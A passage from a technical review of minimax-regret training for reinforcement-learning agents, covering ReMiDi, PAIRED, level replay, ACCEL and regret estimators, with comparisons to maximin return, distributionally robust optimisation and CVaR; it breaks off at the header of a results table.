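An earlier method, SAMPLR, deals with that second problem. As Beukman and colleagues describe it, the method trains the agent on simulated transitions that reflect the real frequencies of whatever the agent can't observe. It assumes that the adversary still chooses every level that occurs in reality, which is false once the adversary chooses only T-mazes.

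### The algorithm and its results

The algorithm for finding BLP policies is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). In its exact form, it trains a new policy and a new adversary in each round and then combines the policies. Beukman and colleagues tested a simpler version, which trains one policy on a stored collection of high-regret levels and starts a new collection after a fixed number of training steps.

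To decide whether a new level belongs in the current collection, ReMiDi replays the agent's actions in the levels from earlier collections and compares the observations. If they match throughout, it rejects the level. If they diverge, it can keep the level but updates the policy only on what happens after the divergence. ReMiDi doesn't train on the old collections again, so the policy could forget what it learned there.

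The first experiment used a one-step game with six levels and two actions. The correct action earns 0.1, 0.7 or 1, depending on the level, and the other action loses the same amount. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training reached zero regret on every level. The second version grouped the levels into three pairs, and the two levels in each pair had the same observation but opposite best actions. In one pair both levels had stakes of 1, so the lowest possible worst-case regret was 1. In each of the other two pairs the stakes were 0.1 and 0.7, and the lowest possible worst-case regret was 0.175. Ordinary training soon selected only the first pair and didn't reach the lowest possible worst-case regret on the other two, while ReMiDi reached it on all three.

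They next compared ReMiDi with regret-based training in larger tasks, using 10 random seeds per method. In the maze tasks, they calculated regret exactly from the shortest path to the goal, so errors in estimating regret can't explain the results:

- **T-mazes.** Half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes. Regret-based training ended up almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set.
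- **Blindfolds.** In half of the random mazes, the agent's observations were all zeros. Regret-based training again concentrated on the levels it couldn't improve in, although the agent still solved many of the test mazes. ReMiDi did better.
- **Levers.** One of 64 levers was correct, and the agent could see which one in only half of the random levels. The stakes were 1 when the answer was visible and 10 when it was hidden. Both methods found the hidden lever about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, while the agent from regret-based training was effectively guessing.

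MMER's guarantee would be just as weak without the higher stakes for hidden levers. If all stakes are 1, guessing a hidden lever gives an average return of −0.97, so its regret is about 1.97. An agent that picks a visible lever correctly with probability q has a regret of 2(1 − q), which stays within that limit as long as q is at least 1/64. MMER therefore still allows the agent to ignore the visible answer and guess. However, equal stakes would weaken the adversary's incentive to choose hidden levers early in training.

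The last experiment used simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk while the level distorted its movements. In others, it had to guess the correct sign of one of its actions, and received a reward of 10,000 if it was right or −10,000 if it was wrong. The researchers then tested how well each robot walked without distortions.

| Robot | Mean return, regret-based training | Mean return, ReMiDi |
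|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. But the researchers designed the tasks to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, in some of which one policy can do well in every level. They also think the rough regret estimates in current methods lessen the problem, so it may matter more as the estimates improve.

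Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi only with adversarial methods in these larger tasks. Domain randomization would have kept training on ordinary mazes about half the time. The experiments therefore show that ReMiDi fixes a weakness of minimax regret, but not that it outperforms training for average return.

### Costs and later work

A full BLP solution may need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round requires an equilibrium between the agent and the adversary. No current method guarantees that training with neural networks will reach one. The ReMiDi experiments used two to four rounds in the larger tasks, and a fixed amount of training was assumed to be enough for each.

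ReMiDi also has to check whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. This is easy when levels are deterministic, as they were in the experiments, because it can replay the actions in the earlier level. When levels involve chance, the designer could treat the random seed as part of the level or train a model to predict which observations are likely.

Later research has mostly changed how training selects levels instead of adopting BLP. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), who include Beukman, accept that irreducible regret is a poor guide to where an agent can still learn. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, their adversary maximises a score, such as regret, plus a bonus for spreading its choices across levels. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 is still about 37% as likely to be chosen as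 a T-maze with a regret of 1, so the agent keeps practising it. As the maze's regret approaches zero, the adversary chooses it very rarely.

With regret as the score, Monette and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm converges to a point where neither side can gain much from a small change. This is weaker than the equilibrium BLP assumes, but earlier methods had no convergence guarantee. The bonus also changes the objective, so the solution is no longer exactly minimax regret. Beukman and colleagues had anticipated this approach in 2024 and argued that it would improve performance but still waste training on levels where the agent can't improve.

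Another response is to replace regret with a "learnability" score of p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate in a level. The score is highest for levels the agent solves about half the time. *No Regrets* (2024) cites regret stagnation as one reason to train on learnability directly, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels this way.

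Learnability would help in the lever game. A hidden lever, which the agent finds 1/64 of the time, scores only 0.015, while a visible lever that it finds half the time scores 0.25. But learnability can fail in the original T-maze example. An agent that flips a coin there succeeds half the time, so both T-mazes get the highest possible score, although the agent has nothing left to learn in them. An ordinary maze that the agent never solves scores 0.

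## Worst-case return and distributionally robust optimisation compared with regret

Minimax regret stalls on levels where every available policy falls well short of the best return. An objective that uses the worst return itself, with no benchmark, stalls on levels where even the best return is low. Maximin return is the simplest such objective, and it amounts to Wald's rule applied to policies:

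maximise over π the minimum over Λ of V(π; Λ)

A single level always attains this minimum, just as one always attains the largest regret, so the objective ranks policies by their lowest return on any level.

### Maximin return when some levels pay little

In the mouse example, walls block the cheese in level U, so every policy gets a return of 0 there. Returns are never negative, so every policy's worst-case return is 0, and the corner-seeker, the imperfect cheese-seeker and a mouse that never moves all tie for first place. Level U doesn't affect the ranking under minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret there, and the cheese-seeker comes first.

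Theorem 4 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises the example. Find the best achievable return in each level, and write F for the lowest of these values. The theorem says that some maximin-optimal policy earns, in every level, only the smallest return that is still at least F. The argument has three steps:

1. No policy's lowest return can exceed F, since F is the most that any policy can get in the worst level.
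2. A policy that is optimal in every level has a lowest return of F, so F is the maximin value.
3. Take a policy that earns F in the worst level and as little as possible in the others without going below F. Its lowest return is also F, so it is maximin-optimal too.

Dennis and colleagues had made the same point informally, that once a policy earns F in every level, maximin return does not reward it for improving in any of them.

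Removing the unsolvable mazes only partly helps. Suppose the cheese is always within reach, the farthest cheese is 70 steps away and γ is 0.99, so that F is about 0.50. The pure corner-seeker is no longer maximin-optimal, because it gets 0 in level B. But in a maze with the cheese eleven steps away, where the best return is 0.90, a mouse can average 0.50 and still be maximin-optimal. It could fetch the cheese in 55% of episodes and go to the corner in the rest. Its regret would be 0.40, which is a large loss in an easy maze.

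A maximin-optimal policy's regret in any level is at most the best return there minus F. If the best return is the same in every level, this difference is zero, and maximin return ranks all policies exactly as minimax regret does. The problem grows as the best achievable return varies more between levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare F to the regret stagnation in the T-mazes, because in both cases the policy cannot improve in the worst level. The problem also affected their maximin training runs, where the adversary collected mostly unsolvable mazes.

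### Distributionally robust optimisation

Supervised learning has a more flexible worst-case rule. It usually measures a model by its loss, so lower is better. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose largest average loss over a set of distributions is smallest:

minimise over f the maximum over P of R(f; P)

Here f is a model, P is a distribution in the set, and R(f; P) is the model's average loss on P. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is ordinary training to minimise average loss. If it contains every level distribution and the loss is negative return, DRO is maximin return. Most applications use a set between these extremes.

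One common set contains every distribution within some distance r of the training data. The usual distance, called the Wasserstein distance, is the least average movement of data points that would turn one distribution into the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study how well such a model does on one particular deployment distribution. They measure its excess loss there, which is its regret on that distribution, and prove that with high probability it is at most the sum of four terms:

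- the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest distribution in the set, multiplied by how fast the loss can change as the data move
- a penalty for robustness, which grows with r
- the lowest achievable loss in training minus the lowest achievable loss in deployment
- a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples

A larger r reduces the distance but increases the penalty. No choice of r changes the third term. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.40 in training and 0.05 in deployment, that term alone is 0.35, so in an easy deployment environment the bound allows a model's loss to be far above the lowest achievable.

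The bound doesn't prove that DRO does better than ordinary training. In an example from Li and colleagues, a decision x between 0 and 1 has a loss of |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. For any r below 1, DRO chooses x = 1, just as ordinary training does. The penalty in the bound is r, which cancels the entire reduction from the shorter distance.

The designer also has to choose r. Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, where the designer instead sets a tolerable loss and the method limits how quickly losses can rise above it as the distribution shifts further. In their analysis, DRO has the better bound if the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can have the better bound if the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

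Another common set contains all mixtures of a few known groups, such as patients from different hospitals. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) notes that DRO then minimises the largest loss in any one group. To see how this differs from regret, suppose there are two groups, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.40 in group 1, where outcomes are hard to predict, and 0.05 in group 2.

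| | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 0.40 | 0.05 | | |
| Model X | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model Y | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

DRO picks X because its worst-group loss is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for Y. X's loss in group 2 is seven times what is achievable, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is below X's loss in group 1. DRO would still pick X if its group 2 loss rose to 0.40. Worst-case regret picks Y, whose loss is 0.05 higher than X's in group 1 and 0.29 lower in group 2. X has the lower average loss only if group 1 makes up more than about 85% of the population.

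### Minimising the largest regret instead

Agarwal and Zhang call the regret version of DRO minimax regret optimisation (MRO). It subtracts the lowest loss that any model in the same class could achieve on each distribution:

minimise over f the maximum over P of [ R(f; P) − min R(f′; P) ]

The learner estimates losses on the other distributions by reweighting its training examples. Agarwal and Zhang's main theorem says that, with high probability, the trained model satisfies this bound on every distribution in the set:

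regret on P ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + sampling error

The first term is small if some model in the class comes close to optimal on every distribution at once. It corresponds to M* in the earlier theorem about policies that can't see the level.

The sampling error depends on how much weight the rarest examples get. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training data and 90% of deployment. Each of its examples has a weight of 90, and the root mean square of all the weights is about 9. The main part of the error is proportional to 9/√n, where n is the number of training examples, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the models and of the set of distributions. For a million examples, 9/√n is 0.009.

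The corresponding guarantee for DRO limits the loss, not the regret:

loss on P ≤ lowest achievable worst-case loss + sampling error

The right-hand side of DRO's bound is the same for easy and hard distributions. In the two-group example, the bound guarantees only that the loss in group 2 is at most about 0.40. MRO's bound guarantees a regret of at most about 0.05 in each group if the only models to choose from are X, Y and a specialist for group 2 that does badly in group 1.

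Agarwal and Zhang use a biased coin to show that DRO can be driven by noise. A learner must predict the coin's outcome with one number, f, when the probability of heads, μ, is between 0.5 and 1. The loss is the squared error, which averages (f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The second term is noise that no prediction can remove, and it is largest for a fair coin. DRO gives 0.5, the best prediction for the fair coin, and has a regret of 0.25 if the coin always lands heads. MRO gives 0.75, so its regret is never more than 0.0625. The arithmetic is the same as in Che and colleagues' example of a signal of unknown quality.

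MRO therefore has the advantage when noise levels differ widely between distributions, but Agarwal and Zhang consider DRO reasonable when noise levels are similar. Even in the coin example, DRO's prediction is closer to the truth if μ is below 0.625.

Regret can also be easier to estimate than loss. For squared error and a convex class of models (one that contains every weighted average of its members), MRO's sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The worst-case loss of a DRO model can't in general approach its minimum faster than 1/√n, because losses vary more from sample to sample than regrets do.

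Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, make the comparison more precise for linear regression when an adversary can shift the data by a limited distance. As that distance approaches zero, DRO's regret shrinks at the best possible rate. For larger shifts, DRO matches the best possible rate in some problems, but in others its regret is too high by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. MRO attains the best rate, and so does a simpler method that uses a particular penalty on large coefficients.

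A controller designed for the worst disturbances may perform poorly when the actual disturbances are milder. According to *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025), several researchers have proposed minimising worst-case regret to make robust controllers less conservative.

### The need for a benchmark

DRO needs only the losses of the models under consideration, while MRO also needs the lowest achievable loss on each distribution. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first trains a separate model for each distribution to get these lowest losses. It then alternates between training one model on a mixture of the distributions and shifting the mixture towards those where that model's regret is high. The computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions, so the method is practical only for a modest number, and a maze game has far too many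 levels to train a separate policy for each.

A wrong benchmark can change the choice. Suppose the designer believes the lowest achievable loss in group 1 is 0.10, when it is actually 0.40. The largest regret is then 0.30 for X and 0.35 for Y, so MRO picks X. With a benchmark of 0 in both groups, regret would equal loss and MRO would be the same as DRO.

*Distributional Robustness in Output Feedback Regret-Optimal Control* (2025) measures its controllers' regret against one that knows every future disturbance. No real controller can match this benchmark, so some regret remains however good the design is. The same is true for an agent that can't see which level it is in.

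A benchmark can also come from a model that nobody would deploy. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two distributions, shown here with a small gap of 0.01 between two of the losses.

| | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

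MRO picks model 2, and DRO picks model 3. Agarwal and Zhang think DRO is arguably right, because model 3 is only 0.01 worse than model 2 on distribution 1 and 0.5 better on distribution 2. MRO picks model 2 because of the menu dependence that Chernoff objected to. Model 1 sets a benchmark of 0 on distribution 1. Without model 1, the largest regrets of models 2 and 3 would be 0.5 and 0.01, so MRO would also pick model 3. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

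*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) criticises minimax regret more broadly, for giving as much weight to missed gains in favourable scenarios as to avoidable losses in unfavourable ones. The resulting decision may even protect less against the worst case than one based only on the predicted scenario. But the paper also gives a case where regret has an advantage. If customers can be arbitrarily far away, the worst-case cost of a delivery hub is infinite wherever it is placed, while the worst-case regret can still be finite.

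### When the absolute outcome matters

Regret counts equal shortfalls from the best achievable return as equally bad, even if one leaves a good result and the other a disaster. Suppose the best achievable return is 0.9 in an easy level and 0.3 in a hard one. A cautious policy gets 0.5 in the easy level and 0.3 in the hard one, so its largest regret is 0.4. An ambitious policy gets 0.9 and 0, so its largest regret is 0.3. Minimax regret selects the ambitious policy, even if a return of 0 in the hard level means that a patient dies, whereas maximin return selects the cautious policy because its lowest return is 0.3 rather than 0.

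A defender of regret can reply that the reward function is wrong. If a death counts as −5 instead of 0, the ambitious policy's regret in the hard level is 5.3, and minimax regret also picks the cautious policy. But the designer must then know how bad a death is relative to the other outcomes, and must have written that into the reward for a level that may be very rare.

Marklund and colleagues include the 2025 paper on goal misgeneralization among the works that measure performance only against the optimum. Their own scale runs from the value without any agent (the baseline) down to the value of a simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences (the orthogonal value). For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

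V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal value)

In the grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state that people have already reached, and 3.7 comes from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that gets 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic because it has undone half of the total benefit.

Agents with the same regret can fall at very different points on this scale. With a baseline of 8 and an orthogonal value of 0, an agent with a regret of 5 gets 9 if the best agent could get 14. If the best agent could get only 9, the same regret leaves the agent with 4, which is 0.5-catastrophic.

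Maximin return suits a designer who cares most about avoiding a low absolute return and can exclude levels where a low return is unavoidable. It is also convenient when the best achievable return is about the same on every level, because it then gives nearly the same ranking as regret without needing a benchmark. Neither condition holds for the mouse mazes.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Marklund and colleagues apply their definition to expected performance, so an agent that usually performs very well but occasionally fails disastrously can still score above the baseline. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in only the worst share s of cases, such as the worst 10%. With s = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as s approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

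When the mouse trains on 99% level A and 1% level B, the corner-seeker's worst tenth of levels is one part B, with a return of 0, and nine parts A, with a return of 1. Its CVaR is therefore 0.90, while the cheese-seeker's is 0.97. The cheese-seeker has the higher CVaR for any s below one third, even though the corner-seeker has the higher average return.

This still depends on how often level B occurs. CVaR is equivalent to DRO over all distributions that multiply a level's training probability by at most 1/s. With s = 0.1, level B's weight can be at most ten times its training probability. If that probability were one in a million, s would have to be below about 0.003% for the cheese-seeker to win. A level that never occurs in training has no effect.

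Unsolvable mazes are a problem for CVaR too. About 18% of the corner mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program generates are unsolvable, so the worst tenth of returns would all be 0 and every policy would tie. Averaging the largest regrets instead would avoid this, but it would again require a benchmark. CVaR of the raw return fits best when the designer trusts the training frequencies, cares about absolute results and doesn't want a single extreme case to determine the outcome.

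Noise can distort CVaR in the same way that it distorts DRO. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) splits a model's average squared error in an environment into the square of the average error, which reflects how far the environment has shifted, and the variance of the errors, which reflects noise. CVaR of the total can give a lot of weight to an environment that is noisy but hasn't shifted.

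MRO subtracts the lowest achievable loss, which removes noise that is the same for every model. This doesn't fully remove noise in the inputs, because the effect of that noise depends on how heavily a model relies on each input. Londschien therefore applies CVaR only to the squared average errors and adds the ordinary average of the variances.

In one example, 90% of the environments have a shift of size 1 in one direction and 10% have a shift of size 3 in another. Anchor regression, an existing method, penalises the average squared shift error. To cover the rare shifts, it needs a penalty ten times as large, which also makes the model less accurate in the common environments. The CVaR version with s = 0.1 covers the rare shifts without increasing the penalty.

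Londschien also trained models to predict taxi fares from about six million New York trips in July 2019, and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. He treated each of 261 pickup zones as an environment. Combining a smaller s with a smaller penalty reduced the average loss in the worst tenth of zones and kept the overall average similar. This held for linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks, although his proof covers only linear models.

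With a smaller s, the penalty also depends on fewer environments, which makes the fitted model more variable. In one of three simulated examples, a smaller s could increase the loss when there were fewer than 1,000 training observations.

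## How training approximates minimax regret

A maze game has too many levels to train a separate policy for each, so a training system has to estimate which level has the largest gap between the best achievable return and the current policy's return, and what the best achievable return in that level is. Minimax regret is defined as if both were known.

### A game between a policy and an adversary

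Treat training as a zero-sum game. One player picks a policy π, an adversary picks a level distribution Λ, and the first player loses the regret G(π; Λ), which the adversary gains. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. At an equilibrium,

maximum over θ of G(π; θ) = G(π; Λ) = minimum over π′ of G(π′; Λ)

The first equality holds because the adversary can't raise the regret, and the second because the policy can't lower it. Any other policy has a regret on Λ at least as large as the right-hand side, and its worst-case regret is at least its regret on Λ. So no policy has a lower worst-case regret than π. The argument holds whether or not the policy can see the level, though if it can, the regret at equilibrium is zero.

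The policy can train by ordinary reinforcement learning, because raising average return on the levels the adversary has picked is equivalent to lowering average regret on them. Only the adversary needs a measure of how much better a policy could have done.

Research on this kind of training is called unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and the training system sets them. Each method maps the current policy to a distribution over levels. Dennis and colleagues match these methods to older decision principles. Drawing levels uniformly, whatever the policy, is domain randomization, which corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. Picking the level with the lowest return corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, and picking the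 level with the highest regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule.

They also prove that minimax regret leads to a policy that solves every solvable level under two conditions. First, every outcome is a success or a failure, and returns within each class vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Second, some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret.

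The condition on returns is hard to meet. In the grid mazes of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on how long it takes, and failing earns 0. The returns of two successes can differ by up to 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure, so a slow success in an easy maze can have a larger regret than a failure in a long one.

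### A second agent as the benchmark

Dennis and colleagues' own algorithm is PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks together: the protagonist, which is the policy the designer wants, a second agent called the antagonist, and an adversary that generates levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level by setting the free parameters.
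2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

In an unsolvable maze both agents score 0, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. It gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve those, the adversary has to find harder ones, so training gets harder without a designer scheduling it.

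The estimate equals the true regret only if the antagonist plays optimally. Suppose both agents have learned to run to the corner. In level B, where the cheese is elsewhere, both score 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building more levels like it. Basing the estimate on the antagonist's best episode helps if the antagonist sometimes succeeds. An antagonist that finds the cheese in 10% of episodes has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten episodes, and a single success raises the estimate to 1.

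The adversary can also increase its reward by exploiting accidental differences between the agents. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. They add that the adversary is slow to respond when the agents change because it learns through gradual updates.

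A network that designs whole levels is also hard to train, because it places dozens of walls before it gets any reward. *Improving Regret Approximation* tested a generator of this kind, though with a different regret estimate from PAIRED's. Agents trained on its levels solved 34% of a set of hand-designed test mazes, compared with 76% for agents trained on random mazes.

### Replaying the levels with high regret

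Jiang and colleagues proposed an alternative without a learned generator, called robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥. A random generator proposes levels, and a buffer of fixed size stores the ones where the policy's estimated regret is highest. At each step, the system chooses at random between two actions:

- **Explore.** It samples new levels from the generator, runs the policy in them and estimates its regret. Levels with high enough scores replace the lowest-scoring ones in the buffer. The policy doesn't learn from these episodes.
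- **Replay.** It draws levels from the buffer, trains the policy on them and updates their scores.

The probability of replaying a level depends mainly on its rank in the buffer. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a common version, in which one part of the probability is proportional to 1 divided by the rank and the rest favours levels not replayed recently, because their scores may be out of date. The maze experiments in *Improving Regret Approximation* used a buffer of 8,000 levels and gave the second part a weight of 0.3. With those settings, the top-ranked level gets about 7% of all replays. If the generator produces a level like B once in 100,000 samples, a single copy at the top of the buffer appears more than 7,000 times as often in training as it would under domain randomization.

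The original version of level replay also trained the policy on newly sampled levels, which weakens the minimax regret guarantee. Jiang and colleagues show that if a share p of training comes from replayed levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium policy's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest possible. With p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Training on random levels favours good average performance at the expense of the worst case. Training only on replayed levels avoids this, and in their experiments it also improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, although the policy learned from less data.

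The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose any level, but a buffer contains only levels that the generator has sampled. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, level B never enters the buffer and replay can't produce it. If level B comes up once in 100,000 samples on average and the system samples 50,000 new levels, there is about a 61% chance that it never samples level B.

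Jiang and colleagues also combined the two approaches in REPAIRED, where PAIRED's adversary proposes the levels and each agent has a replay buffer. In the car-racing game, this restored much of the complexity that PAIRED's tracks had lost.

### Editing stored levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds one step to PLR⊥. After training on a replayed level, ACCEL makes small random changes to the level, estimates the policy's regret on the edited level, and stores it if the estimate is high. It can later edit the stored level again, so complex levels can develop from simple ones. ACCEL trains one agent and needs only a desktop graphics processor.

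Suppose the buffer contains only mazes with the cheese in the corner, and an edit moves the cheese a few squares away. If an agent that heads for the corner misses the cheese and the system detects the regret, the edited maze stays in the buffer, and further edits produce more like it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that ACCEL can find such levels even when the generator never samples them, provided the edits can create them. Edits that change only the walls can't, because they never move the cheese.

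Every intermediate level also has to score well enough to stay in the buffer. *Improving Regret Approximation* gives a case where this is difficult, using random mazes with a key and a locked door. In most of these mazes the agent can reach the goal without opening the door. In the rare mazes where the door blocks the way, the agent gets no reward until it learns to fetch the key and use it. In Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, an edit can change the difficulty gradually by adding or removing one box and its square. An ACCEL agent did best in Sokoban.

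| | Source of levels | Source of the benchmark return | Levels it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Learned generator | Antagonist's best episode | Those where the antagonist also fails |
| PLR⊥ | Random generator and buffer | Estimate from the policy's own episodes | Those the generator never samples |
| ACCEL | Random generator, buffer and edits | Estimate from the policy's own episodes | Those that edits can't reach from stored levels |

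### Estimating regret without knowing the optimum

PLR⊥ and ACCEL have no second agent, so they rely on a regret estimator, a formula that turns the policy's own episodes into a score. Most reinforcement learning systems already train a value network, which predicts the return still to come from each state. Write v(s) for its prediction in state s. At each step, the surprise is the reward plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction:

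δ_t = r_t + γ v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

The positive value loss adds up the surprises from each step onwards, counts negative totals as zero, and averages over the episode:

PVL = average over steps t of max( 0, δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + … )

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later prediction errors get. The score is high when the agent does better than the network predicted, which suggests the agent has room to improve. Jiang and colleagues describe the estimate as highly biased, because it measures the agent against predictions about its own current behaviour.

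Their second estimator, maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, replaces that comparison with the highest return so far in the level, R_max:

MaxMC = average over steps t of ( R_max − v(s_t) )

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar score, the max-latest estimator, which takes the policy's actual average return instead of the network's prediction:

max-latest = highest return so far in the level − current policy's average return there

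They compare it with an oracle-latest estimator, which uses the true best return:

oracle-latest = max V(π′; θ) − current policy's average return there

A graph algorithm can calculate the best return in a small maze, but not in most tasks people want to train agents for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the oracle to simulate a better estimator than designers have in practice.

In level B, the best return is 1, but the corner-seeker has never scored above 0, so R_max is 0. If the value network has learned to predict 0, its prediction errors are also 0. PVL, MaxMC and the max-latest estimator then all give a regret of 0, although the true regret is 1.

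The table compares this case with three others, assuming no discounting, a λ of 1, and a value network that predicts the policy's average return throughout each episode. In the lottery level, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does, and the agent has won at least once.

| | True regret | Average PVL | MaxMC and max-latest | Oracle-latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level B, never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
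| Level U (cheese walled off) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level B, solved in 1% of attempts | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lottery level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Estimators that use only the policy's own episodes give the same score to an impossible maze and a solvable one that the policy has never solved. A buffer that drops impossible mazes therefore drops level B too, and the policy never trains on the level that would correct it. MaxMC and max-latest can distinguish the solvable maze from an impossible one after a single lucky success. But a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all of its first 20 attempts.

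The lottery produces the opposite error. R_max records the luckiest result rather than the best average, so it attributes regret to a policy that couldn't have done better. The bandit definition of expected regret includes the same luck. This error doesn't occur in the mouse mazes, where only the policy's own choices are random.

### Scoring levels by learnability

According to *Dreaming in Code*, Rutherford and colleagues found in *No Regrets* (2024) that the common estimators PVL and MaxMC correlate poorly with learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p. *Improving Regret Approximation* cites the same work as showing that both estimators tend to favour levels the policy already solves most of the time. These findings show that the estimators are poor guides to where an agent can improve, which is a different problem from failing to track regret.

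The weak correlation between PVL and learnability is surprising, because under the assumptions of the table the average PVL equals learnability, p(1 − p). A success happens with probability p and exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, and failures count as zero. The mismatch in practice probably comes from inaccurate value networks and from scoring a level on only a few episodes.

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, scores levels without the value network. It runs the policy many times in a large batch of random levels, measures the success rate p on each level and trains on the levels with the highest p(1 − p). *Improving Regret Approximation* used batches of 25,000 levels and kept 1,000 from each. This takes many more episodes than computing PVL or MaxMC, and training took about eleven hours, compared with seven for level replay.

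If a solvable level gives a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy with success rate p has a regret of 1 − p and a learnability of p(1 − p). Learnability is therefore regret multiplied by the success rate, not an estimate of regret. A level that the policy solves 1% of the time has a regret of 0.99 and a learnability of about 0.01, while a level it solves 90% of the time has a regret of 0.10 and a learnability of 0.09. Choosing the second level may speed up learning, but a minimax-regret adversary would choose the first. Level B has a learnability of zero for a pure corner-seeker, so selecting levels by learnability would leave it out of training even if p were measured perfectly.

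Some systems use neither score. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) rewards the level generator for how much the policy improves across a fixed set of evaluation levels, with a penalty if the improvement is uneven. This reward is based on measured progress, but a weakness that doesn't show up in the evaluation levels has no effect on which levels the generator produces.

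### Recent regret estimators

*Improving Regret Approximation*, from January 2026, proposes an estimator called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which looks for chances that the policy wasted. Suppose the value network is accurate and the level involves no chance. Stop an episode at any step t. A better policy could have repeated the same actions up to that point and then continued as the current policy does, so the best achievable return is at least the reward collected so far plus the discounted value of the current state. Taking the best such point gives a lower bound on regret:

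regret ≥ maximum over t of ( r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(t−1) r_{t−1} + γ^t v(s_t) ) − v(s₀)

For example, suppose the predicted return is 0.1 at the start of an episode. The mouse wanders next to the cheese, where the prediction is 0.9, then walks away and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.8. With λ = 1, the PVL of this episode is 0, because the return was lower than every prediction along the way.

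Real value networks make errors, and overestimating the value of a state would inflate the score. The full formula therefore uses only a limited number of future steps, averages over several such limits and takes the mean over the episode. Overestimates are most harmful in impossible mazes, which could appear to have high regret indefinitely. To prevent this, MNA gives a score of 0 to any level that the policy has never solved. This keeps impossible levels out of training, but it also excludes level B if the policy never reaches the cheese there.

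The paper compared estimators on eight hand-designed mazes that the agents hadn't seen in training, with eight runs per method. A second set of eight mazes required the agent to use the key. The table gives average solve rates for agents trained on 13-by-13 levels.

| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that require the key |
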